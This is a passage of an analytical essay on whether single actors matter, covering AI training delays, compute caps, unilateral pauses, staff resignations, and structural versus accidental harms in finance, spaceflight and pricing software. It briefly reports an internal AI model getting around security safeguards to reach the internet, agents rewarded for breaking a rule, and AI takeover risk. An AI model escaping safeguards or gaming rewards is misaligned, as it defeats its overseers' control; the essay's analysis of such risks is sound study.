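Lifland describes the measure as delaying a pretraining run "while not stopping R&D". Anthropic's researchers can keep testing new methods on existing models, and in January the new run can include whatever they have learned. Most of the six weeks would therefore not be lost even if Anthropic were the only AI company, so this example does not show that Anthropic hardly matters because its rivals carry on.

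The figure is therefore weak evidence about whether Anthropic is replaceable. To find that out, a forecaster would have to model Anthropic stopping all work on more capable AI twice, once with its rivals continuing and once with no rivals. If the first stop delayed dangerous capabilities by a few days and the second by the full length of the stop, the rivals would account for the difference.

The delay is also a planned exit, so as evidence it has the same weakness as a well-timed retirement. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent these weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which could slow it more than the late start. Neither the timing nor the other changes were random, and it would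 be hard to separate their effects even with a careful study of what happens by next spring.

OpenAI's delay in September was closer to an accident. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI postponed training its most powerful models after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. The company presumably didn't choose when that would happen. But such an incident may be more likely at a company with a more capable model, so its timing, unlike that of a heart attack, wasn't independent of the race.

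### How many companies have to stop

The gaps between companies give a rough idea of what one of them would achieve by stopping completely. Amodei wrote that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The critical essay *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) expects Anthropic to end up with a lead of less than a month.

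If the leading company stops for good and the others carry on at the same speed, the second company reaches each milestone when it would have anyway, so the stop delays each milestone by the length of the lead. A company with a one-month lead could delay a milestone by one month, whether it stopped for six weeks or for ever, and a company in third place couldn't delay it at all.

If every American company stopped, the same reasoning gives a delay of up to about 6 to 12 months before a Chinese company caught up. If everyone stopped, the delay would last as long as they kept to it. The delays differ only because the number of actors differs, since the actors stop completely in every case. As in the coin vote, replacing actors jointly has a large effect on the date even though replacing a single actor has a small one.

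As in the battery race, however, the rivals might change speed. If they had been learning from the departing company's published research or training their models on its models' answers, they could slow down, and its exit would matter more than its lead suggests. A month's lead today may also shrink later, when the companies behind could use the same AI tools to catch up.

Lifland wants an international agreement because he believes that many years of slower progress are necessary to make the risks very small. The United States doesn't lead China by many years, so American companies could not provide that time by themselves. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that the offer of a deal is serious.

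### Weak and strong measures

Amodei has proposed a law requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day version on its own. The aim is to slow the loop in which AI systems help build better AI systems.

In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much the wait would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI). A wait can delay ASI by more than its own length because it applies again to each new AI model. But researchers can use the previous AI model in the meantime, which Gould and Bostock explain is only slightly behind.

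Comparison with a cruder calculation shows how much that fallback matters. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposed that six more generations of models remain before humans lose control, and that all progress stops during each wait. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days. Gould and Bostock got less than half that, 37 days, for a 14-day wait, although their endpoint is not quite the same.

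In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) proposed limiting what companies use their computing power for. They estimated that capping the share used for capabilities research at 15 percent, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion (a rapid acceleration in which AI improves AI) by about a year.

| Measure | Milestone | Modelled delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
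| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait after each new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait after each new model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait after each new model | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait after each new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
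| 15% cap on computing for capabilities research | Intelligence explosion | About a year | Larsen and Dean |

The difference between 37 and 126 days comes from the strength of the measure, since only the length of the wait changes. The cap has a larger effect mostly because it takes away more of what research needs. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company uses 64 percent of its computing power for capabilities research. A 15 percent cap would remove more than three-quarters of that computing power, while a wait would leave all of it available for work with the previous model.

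The gap between two days and a year reflects different measures as well as different numbers of companies. In the first case one company postpones a single run, and in the last all of them restrict research every day. No comparison in the table changes only the number of companies. If Anthropic alone adopted the 15 percent cap and its rivals carried on, the reasoning about leads implies that the first arrival would slip by about a month at most. The other eleven months of delay would depend on the other companies.

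All the estimates come from the AI Futures Project or its model, so their rough agreement is not independent confirmation. Lifland stresses that his medians come from wide distributions. Larsen and Dean think even a year would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and they would use the year to negotiate something more durable. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), Lifland and Dean judge caps similar to or slightly better than waits. They would ideally combine the two, because a cap slows research immediately and a wait has more effect in the long run.

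### Why nobody wants to go first

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a coordinated slowdown. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg. Leo Gao of OpenAI added in a personal comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

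People in rival companies, with different jobs and different views of one another, described the same pressure. This is some evidence that the pressure comes from the role and would affect anyone who held it. But they had all chosen to work at such companies, and people who thought the pressure was easy to resist might work elsewhere. Executives such as the battery firm's chief executive, who assumed that rivals would speed up, also have an interest in believing that stopping alone would be pointless.

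The pressure has not prevented every delay. OpenAI and Anthropic both postponed training within a few months of the statement, and Lotz reports that both acknowledged that this hurt their competitive position. A company might be able to delay for six weeks but not for a year, so a few short delays don't show how either company would behave if delaying put it at a much greater disadvantage.

Writers on AI safety have argued all autumn over whether a company should stop even if its rivals don't. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, opposed the view that it must "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". He supports working for a global pause. If that fails, he wants the companies that take alignment seriously to be as far ahead as possible, so that they can use their lead for safety research just before the others catch up. Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, replied that this amounts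 to the familiar argument that we are the good guys and should therefore accelerate.

A commenter on StanislavKrym's post illustrated the case against stopping with numbers. Suppose a company believes that superintelligence has an 80 percent chance of going well if the company builds it quickly, but only a 60 percent chance if a competitor does. If a competitor replaces the company, superintelligence arrives at almost the same time, but the chance of a good result falls by 20 percentage points. The race therefore passes the replacement test if the outcome is "somebody builds superintelligence", but not if the outcome is "it goes well".

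This assumes that the company would have won. If it had only one chance in three of winning, the loss from dropping out would be about 7 points. It also assumes that the company is right about itself, though its rivals may each believe the same about themselves.

The calculation changes if stopping might persuade the others to stop. Let p be the probability of that, and suppose a joint pause would raise the chance of a good result to 95 percent. Stopping for good is then the better choice if

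0.95p + 0.60(1 − p) > 0.80

which requires p to be above 57 percent. Few people would be so confident.

In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) proposed a less risky version, in which a company would stop its capabilities research, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume if its pause did not lead others to pause. Suppose the lost time would lower its 80 percent chance to 75 percent. The pause is then worth trying if p is above 25 percent, so a company that can resume needs much less confidence that its rivals will follow.

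Such a pause would also test how the company's rivals respond to its absence. But Irving warned that the evidence would be ambiguous, and that companies tend not to act on ambiguous evidence. A rival might slow down for its own reasons, as OpenAI did in September, or falsely claim to have stopped. Larsen and Dean's plan would help with false claims, because independent auditors would check what each company uses its computing power for.

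### Can one company change the others?

The estimates of delay measure only a company's influence on speed. Amodei wrote that a company can also lead a "race to the top" by showing that safer practices are possible and putting companies that don't adopt them at a disadvantage. Anthropic asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic practices persuaded them. Once a few have done so, he says, other companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

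If he is right, Anthropic could have a negligible effect on when superintelligence arrives but a large effect on how carefully every company builds it. Anyone applying the replacement test would have to swap Anthropic for an equally capable company with ordinary safety practices, then ask what the other companies would do.

There is some evidence that rivals followed, but it is weak. Amodei's account of recruitment is one source, and he has every reason to think well of the strategy. CA23 is a more credible source on this point because it calls the strategy deeply flawed, yet still lists among the arguments for it that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

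A more specific case is embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with roughly an employee's access and judge whether its safeguards are adequate. Anthropic committed to them unilaterally in the autumn, and Amodei notes that a White House accord on superintelligence has since advocated similar steps across the industry. The order of events fits his theory, but we would also expect it if the company and the government were both responding to the same public alarm.

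OpenAI's behaviour is no clearer. Its training delay came two months before Anthropic announced one, so it can't have been a response to the announcement. On the day Amodei published his essay, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared safety standards and limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, but this proposal was not a matching delay. By the first days of December, rivals had hardly had time to respond to Anthropic with delays of their own.

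A company's participation can also speed up its rivals. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objected that Anthropic has to race towards superintelligence to lead by example, and that this induces others to race as well. Amodei accepts that being ahead accelerates the field. If Anthropic had never existed, its rivals might have been slower but less careful. Whether the world would be safer depends on the size of each effect, and nobody has measured either.

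Law could make a single company's influence last. If legislators require a practice that one company has shown to work, the requirement also applies to whoever enters the industry later, including companies that would never have imitated it. The company would then have mattered a great deal at one moment, but replacing it afterwards would change little.

### Staff who leave

The same question arises for individuals. In October 2026, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, a letter to the researchers who had trained with him or on his work. He wrote that he had once played down the dangers so that he could keep doing work he loved.

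The usual objection to leaving is that the company will hire someone else. Alexander objects more specifically that his backup plan relies on careful companies having good alignment teams when they are needed, and each departure weakens those teams. The chemist George faced a similar choice, because refusing a weapons job meant leaving it to someone more eager to do it.

However, the vacancy a resignation leaves may matter less than the publicity it attracts. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reported that after a researcher resigned in September, key staff still at the company publicly endorsed the warning. Anthropic could replace the researcher the next day, but it couldn't undo the publicity. This is why Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, considers it obvious that quitting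 while raising the alarm works. The effect probably shrinks as resignations become more common and newspapers lose interest.

The effect of someone leaving also depends on what they do next. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, explained a move to METR, which evaluates the safety of AI companies' systems. Benton thinks competition pushes every frontier company to invest too little in safety. If so, a safety researcher might achieve more by checking all the companies than by working inside one. A full replacement test would count what Benton does at METR, what Benton's successor does at Anthropic, and what METR's next-best candidate would have done.

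The star scientists' collaborators published less after the death, which suggests that a team can suffer even when its field does not. But this evidence is of limited help in judging what happens when someone leaves a company. A person who leaves can take a new job and give interviews, and the company can search for a successor in a way that a research field cannot.

Bengio addressed many people at once. A company can replace one experienced safety researcher with the next person on its list, but if fifty leave in a month, it may run out of candidates with the same skills. If those who leave are mainly the most worried, and those most willing to replace them are less worried, views within the company will shift even if it fills every position. The company may become more reckless because of that shift or slow down because it has difficulty hiring, depending on how badly it needs the people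 it has lost.

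## Telling such a process from a one-off accident

An investigator can also apply the replacement test to a fault by asking whether the harm would still have happened if one detector had worked or one technician had been more careful. If it probably wouldn't have, the harm was a one-off accident. If another fault would soon have caused the same harm, repairing the first one achieves little.

Flash War, a short story in Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, fits both descriptions. Two countries build AI systems to watch each other's weapons, and each threatens to annihilate the other if it detects an attack. In one version, the systems retaliate automatically, and a malfunction in one of them leads to a war that kills everyone. In the other, people monitor the systems under public orders to retaliate, and the malfunction misinforms one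 of the teams.

Critch accepted that one could call these wars accidents and that more reliable detectors would make them less likely. But the malfunction is deadly only because each country has promised to destroy the other. The malfunction is the trigger, the event that sets off the harm, while the exchange of threats is the standing condition that would have made other malfunctions deadly too. Critch therefore wrote that the labels "harmful accident" and "harmful RAAP" are not mutually exclusive and suggest complementary ways to prevent harm.

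The two versions amount to a replacement test in which people take over from software. Critch decided that the people would obey, but real people might not. In September 1983, when Soviet satellites signaled an American missile launch, the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm and told his superiors so. Whether people are a safer substitute depends on how strictly they must follow orders and on who gets the job.

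### Ten sources of false alarm

Suppose each of ten detectors has an independent 2 percent chance of raising a false alarm each year, and any false alarm starts a war. The chance of avoiding war for 20 years is 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 1.8 percent, so the chance of war is about 98.2 percent. The table compares this with a world that has only one detector.

| Change | Chance of war in 20 years, ten detectors | Chance of war in 20 years, one detector |
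|---|---|---|
| None | 98.2% | 33% |
| Remove one detector | 97.4% | 0% |
| Add a delay that catches nine in ten false alarms | 33% | 4% |
| End automatic retaliation | 0% | 0% |

With one detector, the war is an accident in the ordinary sense, because nothing else would have started it. With ten, removing one lowers the risk of war by less than one percentage point and lengthens the average wait for it from about five and a half years to six. Nine of the ten would have to be removed before war became less likely than not.

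The same is true in hindsight. Suppose war breaks out after five years because the seventh detector failed. If it had worked that day and nothing else had changed, the chance of war in the remaining 15 years would still have been 95 percent. The failure caused this particular war but had little effect on whether a war would happen at some point in the 20 years.

Ending automatic retaliation brings both columns to zero, so the standing condition matters equally in both worlds. They differ only in how much the trigger matters. Finding an important standing condition is therefore not enough to show that the harm was more than an accident.

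The calculation leaves out deliberate attacks, which the threats may have been preventing. It also assumes that the detectors fail independently. If all ten run the same faulty software and always fail together, the chance of war is 33 percent, and removing one detector doesn't change it. The war would look agent-agnostic to someone who tested the detectors one at a time, although repairing the shared software would prevent it.

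### Knight Capital's eighth server

On 1 August 2012, a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician had missed one of eight servers when installing new code. (Knight neither admitted nor denied most of the findings.) That server still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new software reused the signal that had once activated the old code.

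The old code originally stopped sending orders once it had bought or sold enough shares. Knight had moved the check that did this elsewhere in 2005 without retesting the old code, so the eighth server now kept sending orders indefinitely. In 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Knight's staff made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which activated the old code there too.

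By this test, that morning's loss was an accident, because replacing the technician with one who remembered the eighth server would almost certainly have prevented it. The evidence for this is unusually strong, since the seven correctly updated servers handled their orders properly.

But the SEC also found that Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check the installation, and that such a check could have prevented the loss. Knight's system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. Nothing automatically stopped the firm from trading when its losses or holdings grew too large.

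An earlier incident suggests that these weaknesses could cause more than one loss. In October 2011, one of Knight's trading desks mistakenly quoted prices in the real market using test data, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system and added an item to a checklist, but didn't examine whether its other systems could send mistaken orders. The two incidents involved different faults, which is some evidence that the firm would have had another such loss even with a better technician in 2012.

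Knight's disaster required a missed server, a reused signal and old code with a broken stop function. Most missed servers would probably have done much less damage, so the disaster isn't evidence that the next loss would have been nearly as large. It also doesn't show that any other firm in Knight's place would have been as careless, because the SEC's order doesn't compare Knight with firms that had better controls.

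### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by about 1,000 points in under five minutes and recovered most of the loss within the next fifteen minutes. Investigators have had much more trouble finding what triggered the fall than they had finding the trigger at Knight.

A joint report by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) pointed to a mutual fund company, later identified as Waddell & Reed. On an afternoon when traders were already nervous, it began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts (bets on the S&P 500 share index) worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to keep its sales at 9 percent of recent trading volume, regardless of price, so it sold faster when trading was heavier.

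The company had sold as many contracts before. According to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010), which reproduces part of the report, the earlier sale took more than five hours, while the one on 6 May took 20 minutes. This suggests that a slower sale might not have caused a crash. But the market was also under more stress on 6 May, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the selling method from that of the market.

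In 2015, American prosecutors blamed a second participant, Navinder Sarao, who traded from London. Sarao had been "spoofing", which means placing large orders and cancelling them before anyone can accept, to give a false impression of supply or demand. The CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016) reports that these orders made up 20 to 29 percent of all sell orders on the E-mini market that day. Sarao admitted contributing to the extreme imbalance between sell and buy orders.

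Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, examined all the orders in the available market data, millisecond by millisecond, and thought it highly unlikely that Sarao had caused the crash. His spoof orders were well away from the current price, and orders that far away had little or no effect on later prices. The timing also counts somewhat against Sarao as the immediate trigger, because his program's orders were gone by 2:40 p.m. New York time and the steepest fall began at about 2:42.

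Aldrich and colleagues couldn't completely rule out Sarao as a cause of the crash, because some trading programs might have reacted to distant orders and driven other traders away. Sarao's guilty plea doesn't settle the matter either, because a person can commit wire fraud and spoofing without causing a crash. He pleaded guilty to one count of each, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Navinder Singh Sarao*. When a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention, the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 'flash crash' gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) said only that the bogus trades "may have contributed" to the crash.

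The best evidence about the standing condition comes from another paper called *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues. It studies the traders who normally buy from sellers and soon sell to someone else. Together, these traders never held more than about 6,000 contracts net, far fewer than the 75,000 for sale. The fastest of them, the high-frequency traders, didn't significantly change how they traded as prices fell. The market therefore couldn't absorb such a sale even when the high-frequency traders behaved as usual. Replacing one of them with a similar firm probably wouldn't have helped, although a firm obliged to keep buying might have.

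Aldrich and colleagues suggested that any of the millions of actions in the markets that day might have set off the crash. Traders take millions of actions every day, so if the market were always that fragile, it would crash every day. The fragility must therefore have been unusual. Heavy traffic and general anxiety weren't enough to create it. On 9 August 2011, a similarly stressful day, the exchange handled a record number of messages without a comparable crash.

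Researchers can't rerun the afternoon to settle this, because they don't have the trading programs that were active or know how the human traders would have reacted. Even the effect of the exchange's response is uncertain. An automatic safeguard paused E-mini trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover almost immediately. The pause may have worked whatever the trigger was. But at about the same time, the market's data feeds began to label badly delayed price reports as late, and Aldrich and colleagues thought this might have brought buyers back.

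Which trigger regulators blame for the flash crash can affect how they respond. According to UC Santa Cruz's *New paper examines the details behind stock market 'flash crash'* (2016), Aldrich and the other researchers worried that regulators would pursue spoofers instead of restructuring the market. Kirilenko and colleagues noted sudden swings in the market for US government bonds in October 2014, which suggests that such events don't depend on Sarao or on Waddell & Reed. The swings don't show that the same weakness caused both them and the flash crash.

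### The Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The rubber O-rings sealing a joint in one of its boosters had failed in the cold. The night before, engineers at the booster's manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, had advised NASA not to launch below 53 degrees Fahrenheit. NASA's managers challenged the advice, and Thiokol's executives withdrew it.

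The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that managers had largely followed the safety rules, although many people had concluded that they knowingly broke them to keep to the schedule. O-rings had come back damaged from earlier flights. Each time, engineers and managers had followed the proper procedure and judged the risk acceptable, and each decision made the next one easier. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance". If she is right, another manager who had come up through the same organisation would probably have launched too.

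The launch that morning nevertheless depended quite heavily on who was involved. A senior NASA manager had said that he wouldn't launch against the manufacturer's advice, so a Thiokol executive could have stopped the countdown by refusing to withdraw that advice. Several of Thiokol's engineers thought the launch was too dangerous, so the company employed people who would have refused. We can't know whether a refusal would have led to a redesign or only to a launch on a warmer day, followed by a disaster the next winter.

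In 2003, the shuttle Columbia broke apart on its return to Earth because insulating foam had damaged its wing during launch. Foam had struck shuttles many times before, and NASA had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. The investigators, with Vaughan's help, found strong similarities to Challenger. Many of the people had changed in the 17 years between the accidents, yet the organisation had again grown used to a warning sign. The redesigned booster joint did not cause another disaster, so NASA had fixed the O-rings but not its habit of accepting warning signs, much as Knight fixed only the system that had used test data.

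Two disasters are limited evidence. They suggest that the problem could persist after individual managers left, when staff changed gradually, but not that it would have persisted if outsiders had taken over all at once.

### Finding the decisive error

Engineers who debug teams of AI agents often look only for the step that triggered a failure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang et al., 2025) defines a step as a decisive error if correcting it would have made the team succeed. If several steps qualify, the earliest one counts, and the agent that took it is responsible.

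Researchers in 2025 collected records of failures from 127 multi-agent systems, had people label the decisive errors, and asked language models to find them. At best, the models named the right agent 53.5 percent of the time and the right step 14.2 percent of the time. Later that year, in *Abduct, Act, Predict*, West and colleagues improved step accuracy by prompting a model to work out what would have happened if a step had been different. Accuracy rose from 16.7 to 47.5 percent for automatically generated teams, and from 12.1 to 29.3 percent for teams designed by people. Newer models may do better.

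The scores measure agreement with the people who labelled the records, and those people were also judging what would have happened. A more direct check is to correct the step and run the team again many times from that point. If the team then succeeds in 95 of 100 runs, the error was decisive, but if it succeeds in only 20, something else usually goes wrong later.

Even a perfect method of this kind could miss an agent-agnostic process, because it follows one task to its end and nearly always attributes the failure to an agent. In Flash War, it would pick the detector that failed, whether there were nine others or none. When Cahyono's pairs of agents earned points for breaking a rule, correcting one wrong verdict would not have removed the reward. Finding the decisive error helps engineers repair a particular run, but to learn whether the failure will come back, they also have to try other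 agents in the same roles and see how often the team fails.

### Structure as a perspective

Discussions of AI risk often separate accidents, in which a system behaves in ways nobody intended, from misuse, in which someone uses it unethically. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that this leaves out the structure of the situation, meaning the incentives and the environment in which people make decisions. As a possible example they gave the railways of 1914. Interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely, which may have helped to start the First World War even though the trains worked as intended. (Historians still debate this.)

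According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, someone who sees misuse tries to change a malicious person's motives or access, and someone who sees an accident wants a more careful engineer. Someone who takes the structural perspective assumes that changing one agent would often leave the risk about the same. This is close to the replacement test, and they published it two years before Critch's post. They compared such risks to an avalanche, where asking what made the slope so steep may be more useful than asking what set off the snow.

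*Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, by Clarke and Whittlestone, develops the avalanche comparison. Many hikers could set off the avalanche, so dealing with the slope may be easier than stopping every one of them. Clarke and Whittlestone considered this essentially the same idea as Critch's. They also stressed that structure is a perspective and not a category of risk, so it makes little sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural. Accidents and misuse can both have structural causes.

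Both pieces discuss the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Its sensors detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had disabled the brake. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing their unit. Other engineers under the same pressure might also have disabled it. To find out, we would need to know how many teams under similar pressure kept their emergency brakes enabled.

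*Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023) argues that most of the existential risk from AI is structural, like climate change, and that calling a foreseeable disaster an accident excuses developers who should have known better. A commenter replied that people do blame Boeing for the 737 MAX accidents, and that "structural" sounds more like an excuse because it suggests that nobody was specifically at fault. The replacement test can't settle this argument because someone can be to blame even if a substitute would have done the same, as with the battery fire.

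Atoosa Kasirzadeh draws a different distinction, between decisive and accumulative risks, which the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh applies in a commentary on AI and human survival. Decisive risks are those of an abrupt catastrophe, such as nuclear war, that people with centralised control could cause. Accumulative risks weaken connected systems over time until an event the systems could once have withstood brings them down. Vredenburgh gives the example of a financial crisis in which banks gradually reduce their cash reserves. At first, banks that run short can borrow from others, so failures stay small and nobody tightens the rules. Once reserves are low enough, one failure can spread to other banks.

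The distinction between decisive and accumulative risks doesn't match the one between accidents and agent-agnostic processes. Flash War is as abrupt as any decisive risk, yet with ten detectors it hardly matters which one fails. An accumulative risk can pass the replacement test for opposite reasons at different times. Replacing a reckless bank changes little while reserves are high, because the system can absorb its failure, or when they are very low, because some other bank will probably fail instead. The bank matters most in between, when the system can survive ordinary failures but not the reckless bank's.

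The standing condition is therefore worth measuring before anything goes wrong. Central banks do this with stress tests, which estimate whether banks would survive a range of hypothetical shocks. Testing the same system against many shocks shows how fragile it is.

### Can any accident be made to look structural?

An accident, like the battery race, looks less dependent on who was involved when we describe its outcome more loosely. A missed server caused Knight's loss, but some trading firm would have lost money through a software error anyway. A sceptic could say that the process exists only in the description.

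Comparing the trigger with the standing condition on the same outcome answers much of this objection. Suppose 100 trading firms each install new code 50 times a year. Each installation has a 1 in 500 chance of a mistake that causes a large loss, and a double-check would catch nine in ten of these mistakes.

| Outcome | No change | One slip avoided | Every firm double-checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A particular slip causes a loss | 100% | 0% | 10% |
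| A particular firm has a large loss within ten years | 63% | 63% | 10% |
| At least one of the 100 firms does | Practically 100% | Practically 100% | Practically 100% |

A more careful technician and a double-check would both help prevent the particular slip, so the result doesn't favour either explanation. Over ten years at a firm, avoiding one slip makes almost no difference to the risk, but double-checking removes most of it, as we would expect if the missing procedure were the real problem. The most loosely defined outcome would still occur after either change, so anyone who uses it to excuse the technician must also excuse the missing procedure.

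A structural explanation should name a condition and show that changing it would affect the chosen outcome much more than removing the trigger would. People must also be able to change the condition without ending the activity. Closing every stock market would prevent all crashes, but that doesn't explain why one happened in May 2010.

The comparison needs probabilities, and for rare events these are often guesses. Checking whether the disaster recurs can help test them. If a standing condition produces a disaster with a 20 percent chance each year, there is only an 11 percent chance of ten quiet years in a row, so a quiet decade would be fairly good evidence that the estimate was too high. But after a disaster, people usually change the rules as well as the faulty part. A quiet decade may then mean either that the disaster was a one-off accident or that people changed the condition behind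 it.

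## Telling such a process from a group with a shared goal

An army can replace every soldier within a few years and still defend the same border. A firm can replace its staff and stay in the same business, and a cartel (a group of sellers who agree to keep prices high) can outlast the managers who founded it. All three would pass many replacement tests, but they are coordinated collectives, groups whose members act on a shared goal or plan and adjust to one another to achieve it.

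Critch's definition doesn't exclude groups with a shared goal. The people walking to the restaurant all intend to eat together, and *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* compares them to agents who "have settled on a fragile consensus for action". The companies in the Production Web have no such consensus, since each is only trying to keep up with the others. The remedies differ because persuading the walkers not to go to the restaurant would stop the walk, while the companies' directors could all agree that automation had gone too far and still continue automating.

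### Groups that outlast their members

Christian List and Philip Pettit argued in *Group Agency* (2011) that some groups are agents in their own right. Pettit's *Five elements of group agency* (2023) explains that an agent must be able to pursue its goals in varied circumstances, guided by some representation of those circumstances. A simple robot that stands fallen bottles upright qualifies because it has to find each bottle and adjust to its size, shape and position, whereas a sunflower that turns with the sun doesn't qualify because it copes with only one kind of change.

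A corporation has procedures for deciding how to pursue its purposes when circumstances change. Pettit writes that a group agent of this kind adjusts its attitudes "robustly over changes in or of its personnel". Group agents therefore normally survive turnover, so the replacement test alone can't distinguish them from agent-agnostic processes. If new staff run a firm much as the old staff did, and new shopkeepers continue a price war, the test gives the same result for both.

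Failing the test doesn't settle the question either. Pettit describes people on a beach who form a human chain to save a drowning child. They act together, but they aren't a group agent, because they have no procedure for deciding what they would do if there were a life raft, or if the child were on a crumbling cliff. Yet they would fail the test if the chain were only just long enough, because replacing one person with someone who refuses to enter the water would end the rescue.

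Asking whether the participants wanted the outcome doesn't help either. *Leviathans Welcome!* (Paskalev, 2011), a review of List and Pettit's book, gives the example of a family of three deciding whether to buy a car. They should buy one only if they need it and can afford it. Suppose one person thinks both conditions hold, another thinks they need a car but can't afford it, and the third thinks they can afford one but don't need it. Two of the three oppose buying. But if they vote on each condition separately, each passes two to one, and the family buys the car.

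If the family added a third condition, such as having somewhere to park, each of the three members could reject a different condition. Every condition would still pass by two votes to one, so the family would buy a car that every member opposed. A group's deliberate procedure can therefore produce an outcome that no participant wanted, just as competition can.

Ants and bees may form a group agent mechanically, but Pettit argues that people do so only by knowingly playing their parts. People may do so unwillingly, as when someone takes a job to avoid starvation. An investigator can therefore get a clue without replacing anyone, by asking whether the participants know that they are contributing to something the group is doing.

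### Two towns with expensive petrol

Suppose two towns each have three petrol stations, and petrol in both costs much more than we would expect with ordinary competition. In one town, the owners have formed a cartel, and they meet every month to agree on a price and keep minutes. In the other, the owners have never spoken to one another, and each uses pricing software.

Real cartels have left similar records. In the 1990s, the FBI secretly filmed meetings at which executives of rival companies fixed the price of lysine, an additive for animal feed.

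Prices would probably stay high in either town after a change of owner. The cartel would invite the new owner to its next meeting, and a new owner in the other town would probably buy similar software.

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied the effect of such software on petrol stations in Germany, where it became widely available in 2017. They didn't know which stations used it, so they looked for sudden changes in how stations set prices. Two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023), describe the method in a summary with the same main title. The team measured how often each station changed its price, how fast it responded to competitors, and how it responded to oil prices and to the weather. If at least two of these four measures shifted within four weeks, they counted the station as a user. They counted about a fifth of stations as users.

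Stations that buy software may differ from the rest in other ways, so the team relied on differences in adoption that seemed to come from decisions by each brand's headquarters.

Assad and her co-authors found that the software raised margins, the gap between the price of petrol and its cost to the station, by about 15 percent. Margins rose only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, they rose only if every station used the software, and then by almost 40 percent. On a margin of 8 cents a litre, that larger increase adds about 3 cents to the price. Their earlier working paper gave lower figures, 9 percent in general and 28 percent in two-station markets where both stations used the software, so the size of the increases is less certain than the pattern.

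In these small markets, replacing human pricing with software at one station had little effect on margins, and the effect became large only when every station switched.

Clark and Ershov also report that once all the stations had adopted, they became more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise. A station that cuts its price can attract extra customers for a day if its rivals respond the next morning, but if they respond within minutes, it attracts hardly any and so has little reason to cut.

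This pattern fits tacit collusion, in which sellers keep prices high without agreeing to do so. Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any of the petrol brands or software firms, but price records alone can't rule out a private agreement.

### What acting together requires

People can adjust to one another without acting together. In *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, the philosopher Michael Bratman borrows Margaret Gilbert's example of strangers on a crowded pavement who continually adjust their steps to avoid collisions. They respond to one another in complex ways, but they aren't walking together.

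Bratman gives conditions that he considers enough for two people to share an intention to travel to Boston, though he allows that there may be other ways to share one. Each intends that they both go. Each also intends the trip to come about partly through the other's intention, which rules out throwing the other into the boot of a car. Their detailed plans fit together, and they respond to each other along the way. Each will normally keep to the plan only as long as the other does. All of this is largely out in the open between them. They may have different reasons for going.

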